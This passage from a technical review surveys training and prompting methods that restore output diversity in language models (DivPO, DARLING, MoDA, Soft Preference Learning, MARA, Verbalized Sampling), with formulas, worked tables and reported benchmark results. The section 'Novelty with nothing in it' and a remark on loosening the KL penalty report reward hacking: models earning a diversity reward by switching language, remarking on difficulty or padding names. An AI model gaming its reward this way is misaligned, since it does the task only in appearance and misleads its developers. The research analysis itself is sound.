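In a second test, the models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO's answers contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, and the reward model scored them 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 answers from the DPO model used 31 different words, and 11 of the answers included "witness". The DivPO model used 58 different words and got the same average score.

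Much of this advantage disappeared when the original Llama model turned the words into one-paragraph stories. The stories based on DivPO's words had only about 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and counting distinct words is a poor way to tell whether the plots differed. Using the larger model's opinion to define "unusual" came closest to a reader's judgement, but it raised the number of distinct words in the five-word task by only 2% over the original model, compared with 35% for low probability. The small gain may be due as much to the limits of counting words as to the larger model's judgement.

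### Multiplying quality by difference

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* changes the reward instead. Its method, DARLING, samples a group of $n$ responses to a prompt and multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the others that differ from it:

$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(x, y_i) = r(x, y_i) \times \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j),$$

where $d$ is 0 if a classifier judges two responses equivalent and 1 if it does not. GRPO then reinforces responses whose reward is above the group's average.

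Take four jokes about programming, of which two rely on the double meaning of "bug" and the others differ from everything else in the group. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its share is 2/3. With some invented quality scores, the calculation goes like this:

| Joke | Quality | Share that differ | Reward | Above or below average, quality only | Above or below average, DARLING |
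|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bug", first version | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| "Bug", second version | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.53 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| A different joke | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.05 | +0.19 |
| A different, weak joke | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.11 |

Ordinary training would reinforce the first "bug" joke most. DARLING reinforces only the third joke, and still discourages the fourth because being different does not make up for its low quality.

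Multiplying quality by difference assumes that the quality scores have a meaningful zero. Bradley-Terry scores do not, since only the gaps between them matter. Adding 100 to every score in the table would leave the reward model's predictions unchanged, but the rewards would become about 67 for both "bug" jokes and 100 or more for the other two, so quality would hardly affect them. With negative scores, the multiplication favours repetition, since a response scoring −3 gets −2 if a third of the group repeats it and −3 if it is unique. A developer therefore has to put the scores on a sensible positive scale first. Adding normalised scores for quality and difference avoids the problem and worked almost as well in the paper's tests.

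The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. To measure variety, they used NoveltyBench, which counts the distinct answers among ten responses. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4o to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline and corrects for length.

| | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
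|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO on quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | – | – |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING kept the smaller model's variety, increased the larger one's, and won more comparisons than training on quality alone. But unlike the GRPO baseline, it also left out GRPO's usual step of dividing each response's advantage by the spread of the rewards in its group. If eight responses score almost the same, this division makes tiny, mostly random differences count as much as large ones.

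When the researchers also left the division out of ordinary GRPO, the 8B model's win rate rose to 52.6%, fairly close to DARLING's 55.2%. On creative-writing prompts from a second benchmark, the two were practically tied at 68.1% and 68.8%. The quality gain from rewarding difference is therefore smaller than it appears in the main table. The gain in variety shrinks much less, since GRPO without the division still produced only 2.28 distinct answers. DARLING needed both changes, because it produced only 3.35 distinct answers when the researchers put the division back.

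DARLING also helped with competition mathematics, where a program checks the answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 26.9% of problems on a single attempt after training with DARLING, compared with 23.4% after ordinary GRPO. It solved 61.0% at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 53.4%. This is good evidence for the exploration argument, because the model got better at finding answers as well as at varying its methods.

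### How far the classifier rests on people

DARLING is the closest language-model counterpart to QDHF, because people's judgements of whether answers differ affect its training. Its researchers trained a classifier on only 1,000 of the labels that NoveltyBench's researchers wrote, and it matched the human labels on 78% of 100 further pairs. With so few test pairs, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 70% to 85%. GPT-4o and o1-mini matched the human labels less well, so the labels seem to add something that a general-purpose model lacks.

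The classifier takes only the two responses as input, not the prompt, so it cannot apply one standard to stories and another to factual questions. Jain and colleagues found this distinction to be important.

NoveltyBench, the main measure of success, counts distinct answers with a classifier trained on the same labels as DARLING's. If those labels mark a trivial change as a real difference, DARLING will produce that change and NoveltyBench will count it as a distinct answer.

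The paper's leather wallet example shows how this might happen. The user asks for one shop to try first and says the whole thought process isn't needed. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of reasons. The researchers count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. But the user didn't ask for the reasons and would probably regard both answers as the same suggestion.

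For mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B, rather than people, labelled pairs of solutions as using the same or different strategies. The classifier learned to imitate those labels, with 89% agreement on 200 pairs.

### Distance rewards in 2026

Newer methods often measure difference with sentence embeddings, which need no labels. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one called MoDA. During training, the same model answers each prompt six times, with instructions such as "You are role 3". The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ. This makes them a little like six unlabelled cells of an archive.

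Each response earns a reward for its distance from the nearest of the other five, so two identical responses earn none. DARLING averages the distances instead, which can give two identical responses a high reward if the rest of the group is far from both.

The reward for difference also has a quality gate. The researchers score five responses from the original model and set the threshold at

$$\tau = s_{\min} + a\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s}),$$

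where $s_{\min}$, $\bar{s}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest, average and highest scores and $a$ is a setting. If the original responses score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and $a$ is 0.5, a new response needs a score of 3, which is below the original average. At such a setting the gate removes rubbish but not mediocrity. A separate quality reward pushes scores up, and levels off for responses well above the threshold so that quality does not drown out difference.

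The trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 40 different shades of blue when asked for one 100 times, compared with about 18 before training. Across the tests, *Forty Shades of Blue* reports an embedding-based diversity of 0.482, against 0.274 for the best version of DivPO, and a Vendi-type effective number of 4.4 against 2.86. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was 7 points higher than DivPO's and 10.3 points higher than the original model's. These are among the strongest results for this kind of training. The accuracy gain over the original model doesn't show how much the diversity reward contributed, because the quality reward alone might have raised accuracy. Embedding distance was both the reward and a main measure of diversity, so any differences that embeddings exaggerate would inflate the diversity scores.

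MoDA's most useful feature may be that its variety is optional, whereas DARLING builds variety into every answer. With MoDA, someone who wants Einstein's birthday can leave out the role instruction and get a single ordinary answer.

In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play characters. An AI judge compares two responses twice, with their order swapped, and the pair counts only if the same response wins both times. The preference reward shrinks with length, so a winner twice as long as the shortest one gets half. The researchers also reward responses whose embeddings are farther from the group's average. They report about 30% more clusters of responses on average, and a slower loss of entropy than with GRPO.

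Their diversity reward switches off when all the responses are about equally far from the group's average, on the assumption that they are too similar. But four responses that all differ equally from one another are also equally far from their average, so an ideally varied group gets no diversity reward either. The method also combines the preference and diversity rewards in a weighted sum, so each response still gets a single number.

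### Novelty with nothing in it

Any reward for diversity can encourage superficial differences. In one experiment, DARLING replaced its classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group. On general prompts, the 8B model won about as many comparisons as it did with the classifier, but it gave only 3.59 distinct answers instead of 5.49. In mathematics, the model often earned the reward by switching to another language or remarking on how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell to 22.5%, slightly below the accuracy from training without a diversity reward.

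MoDA's designers expected such tricks, so they penalise excessive length, the wrong language, and responses that mention the role label. Models can also exploit rewards for specific features. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* describes separate rewards for variety in genre, tone, style and named entities such as characters and places. A model could raise its entity reward by using unusually many or few names, so the researchers also tested a penalty that keeps the number of names close to the baseline model's.

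*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment in which several language models responded to one another over 200 rounds. Training rewarded them for responses that differed in meaning from recent ones, from the early part of the conversation and from the other models' writing. Measured diversity rose substantially, but the researchers concluded that this reward was not enough to sustain variety without degeneration, although they leave open whether a different reward would work. Lehman and Stanley's robots had the same problem when they could wander into empty space.

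### Paying directly for entropy

Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the KL penalty's two jobs separate settings. One number, $\alpha$, rewards entropy, and the other, $\beta$, rewards responses that the reference model finds probable. The best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, this is the standard solution. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the influence of both the scores and the reference model's probabilities. In the table, $\beta$ is fixed at 0.1. The middle column is for a neutral reference model and raters who split 80/20, and the right-hand column is for two equally good responses that the reference model produces 90% and 10% of the time.

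| $\alpha$ | Share of the response that 20% prefer | Share of the rarer of two equally good responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 39% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% |

At $\alpha = 1$ the policy reproduces the raters' split, apart from the remaining influence of the reference model. Like DPO, SPL can learn directly from comparisons, using the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

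Users can get more varied text by raising the temperature, but temperature acts on each token separately. If a higher temperature gives every token a 0.5% chance of being nonsense, a 200-token response has a 63% chance of containing some. SPL flattens the probabilities of whole responses, so in theory a better response always stays more probable than a worse one. In Slocum and colleagues' example, a DPO model keeps naming its fictional doctor Amelia, and at a temperature of 1.4 one of its stories breaks down into fragments of code. The SPL model's stories vary the doctor's name and relatives and stay readable.

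Slocum and colleagues compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, and beat every other sampling method they tried in six. On the hardest school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, SPL outperformed DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. On easy and medium problems, plain DPO did best. Quality fell as $\alpha$ increased, and at the highest settings one of the diversity measures fell too. They recommend a value of $\alpha$ well short of the one that reproduces people's preferences in proportion; one likely reason is noise in the raters' judgements.

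In a later, less favourable comparison, *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) found SPL unstable across models. On Llama 3.1 8B it gave the least varied answers of all the methods tested, and on two Llama models its quality fell below that of the model before training. Their own methods, which maximise entropy while requiring the average score to stay as high as RLHF's, gave more varied answers than RLHF in every setting.

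QEMPO-KL, one of Pan and colleagues' two methods, uses the same loss as SPL when it learns from existing comparisons, with the constants written differently. The settings they chose correspond to an $\alpha$ of 0.014 and a $\beta$ of 0.01. Any difference between the results of SPL and QEMPO-KL must therefore come from the settings or chance. The comparison is still a useful warning that the method is easy to tune badly. Pan and colleagues' other method drops the reference model, which leaves the reward model as the only safeguard against bad text.

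Entropy also counts wordings, not ideas. A model can raise it by telling one joke in a thousand ways.

### Lifting good answers that are rare

GX-Chen and colleagues start from a different complaint, that equally good responses keep the odds they had in the reference model. Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that all good responses become equally likely. Two responses $a$ and $b$ have the same probability under the best policy when

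$$r(a) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a) = r(b) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b).$$

MARA picks an anchor, which is a good response with high probability under the reference model, and raises the rewards of the other good responses until this equation holds. It leaves the rewards of responses that are not good enough unchanged.

In the geometry problem, the model uses coordinates nine times as often as a classical proof. At $\beta = 0.1$, raising the reward for the proof from 1 to 1.22 changes the target split from 90/10 to 50/50. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety without a loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

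For long texts the adjustment can be much larger. If an odd response has a log-probability 100 lower than the anchor's, MARA adds 10 to its reward at $\beta = 0.1$. This is harmless if the response is good, but if the reward model has overrated nonsense, MARA will make it as likely as the best answer. Spreading probability evenly over good texts also favours ideas that can be worded in more ways. If a comedy has 99 acceptable wordings and a tragedy has one, the model will produce the comedy 99% of the time.

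Other recent methods also change the target or how training approaches it. Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to common outcomes getting extra reinforcement because they appear more often, so they divide each outcome's reward by its probability. *Beyond Mode Collapse* builds a target distribution over each group of sampled responses and trains the policy towards it with an approximation of forward KL. Such a target can protect an alternative only if it appears in the sample. Loosening the KL penalty is riskier. *SAGE* (2026) notes that, in training with verifiable rewards, removing, weakening or replacing the penalty can widen the range of solutions but often leads the model to exploit the reward or lowers its accuracy on the first attempt.

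### Prescribing the mix of viewpoints

Dierking and colleagues treat variety of opinion as something a developer should specify. Their objective adds a second penalty to the standard one:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, q).$$

Here $p_\pi$ is how often the policy expresses each viewpoint, $q$ is how often the developer wants it to, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the new penalty. Dierking and colleagues prove that the best policy changes only how often each viewpoint appears. Among responses that share a viewpoint, the relative probabilities stay as ordinary RLHF would have made them. The share of viewpoint $s$ becomes

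$$p^*(s) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\; q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)},$$

a compromise between what RLHF would produce and what the developer asked for.

The penalty has to be strong to have much effect. In the 80/20 example at $\beta = 0.1$, a model trained with RLHF alone would express the minority viewpoint about once in a million responses. If the developer wants an even split and sets $\lambda$ equal to $\beta$, the minority viewpoint appears in 0.1% of responses. Raising that to 20% requires a $\lambda$ nine times as large as $\beta$.

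The practical version, stance-distribution matching, relies on AI judges. One identifies prompts that touch on the chosen disagreement, such as individualism versus collectivism, and another places each response on a scale between the two sides. Training then compares the mix of positions across all relevant prompts with the target. This takes less computing, but it controls variety only across prompts. A model could meet an even target by always giving individualist advice about work and collectivist advice about family. Dierking and colleagues consider a target pooled across prompts more natural, since few users need a model to take a different position each time they repeat a question. In a preliminary test with Llama 3 8B, the method increased the reward on one disagreement while moving the mix of positions on another closer to its target.

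In this design the developer explicitly chooses the disagreements, the scale and the target. A standard reward model also sets a mix of viewpoints, but nobody has to state what it is. The mathematics works equally well whether the target matches a national survey, splits views evenly or serves a company's commercial interests. An even split on vaccine safety would be misleading, and a survey of one country would impose its majority's views on users elsewhere. Dierking and colleagues leave open how to choose targets. Users might reasonably want a say in the target, or at least to know what it is.

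### Keeping the range that pretraining learned

Fine-tuning on examples can narrow the range of a model's responses even before any training with rewards. Springer and colleagues propose annotation-anchored training, which separates what a response is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, each document begins with labels, such as the topic "family relationships" and the action "departure". During fine-tuning, the model sees the labels for each example answer but does not learn to predict them. It learns how to write a helpful answer on a given subject without learning the narrow range of subjects in the fine-tuning data. When someone uses the model, it first generates labels and then a response that fits them.

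On a story-writing test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between an ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. Springer and colleagues report up to six times less collapse than with standard fine-tuning, and their models became more varied with size, whereas ordinary fine-tuned models become less varied. The main drawback is that the labels have to be in the pretraining data, so a developer can't use the method to repair an existing model. The labels also capture only some kinds of difference, so two stories about a family departure could still have the same ending.

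### Asking for several answers at once

A user can't retrain a commercial model but can change the prompt. Verbalized Sampling replaces "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request, so it repeats the same joke when asked for one but gives different jokes when asked for a list, because a typical list contains different jokes. According to the researchers, asking for probabilities makes the model imitate the distribution of jokes in its pretraining data. Users can ask for more unusual answers by setting a maximum probability.

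In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a coffee joke gives the same pun about getting mugged, but it gives five different jokes when asked once for five jokes with their probabilities. The paper reports that in creative writing, the second kind of prompt produces 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompting, with 25.7% higher scores from human evaluators and no loss of factual accuracy or safety. More capable models benefited more.

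These gains support Jang and colleagues' evidence that post-trained models still have information about alternatives they rarely offer. But the Verbalized Sampling prompt recovered only 66.8% of the base model's diversity. When Springer and colleagues asked for several stories at once, tuned models were also less varied than their base versions, though the prompts did not ask for probabilities and so did not test Verbalized Sampling directly. Both sets of results indicate that part of the loss is in the model's weights and that changing the prompt doesn't recover it.

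Prompts meant to add variety don't always do so. *Forty Shades of Blue* also tested String Seed of Thought, a prompting method that uses random strings to make answers less predictable. It produced about 16 shades of blue in 100 responses, slightly fewer than the unmodified model.

Different users can also get similar lists. If every student gets much the same five essay topics, each student has more choice, but the essays as a whole may still be much alike. Lists are also less practical for long texts, because the model has to write five stories for a user who may want one, and the researchers found that quality dropped when they requested too many responses at once.

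### Whose idea of a difference

| Method | What changes | What counts as a difference | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Training pairs | Low probability, rare words or a model's opinion | No people |
| DARLING | Reward | A classifier's verdict that two responses are not equivalent | NoveltyBench's researchers; a language model for mathematics |
| MoDA | Reward | Embedding distance from the nearest response | No people |
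| Soft Preference Learning | Objective | Any difference in the text | No people |
| MARA | Rewards of good responses | Any difference in the text | No people |
| Stance-distribution matching | Objective | Position on a chosen scale of opinion | A language model, on a scale the developer chose |
| Annotation-anchored training | Pretraining data and fine-tuning | Labels such as topic and action | No similarity judgements |
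| Verbalized Sampling | Prompt | Whatever the model lists as separate answers | No people, though people rated the results |

DARLING is the only method in the table that learned from people which responses differ, using their yes-or-no judgements of whether two responses were equivalent. None of the methods trains on the judgements QDHF uses, in which people choose which of two responses is more like a third. DARLING's formula would allow this, because $d$ can be any measure of distance, including one learned from similarity judgements. Collecting those judgements would be harder. QDHF needs new ones for each task, whereas a chatbot needs a measure that also works for prompts nobody has judged. DARLING uses a classifier trained on 1,000 labels for this purpose, and it gets roughly one pair in five wrong.
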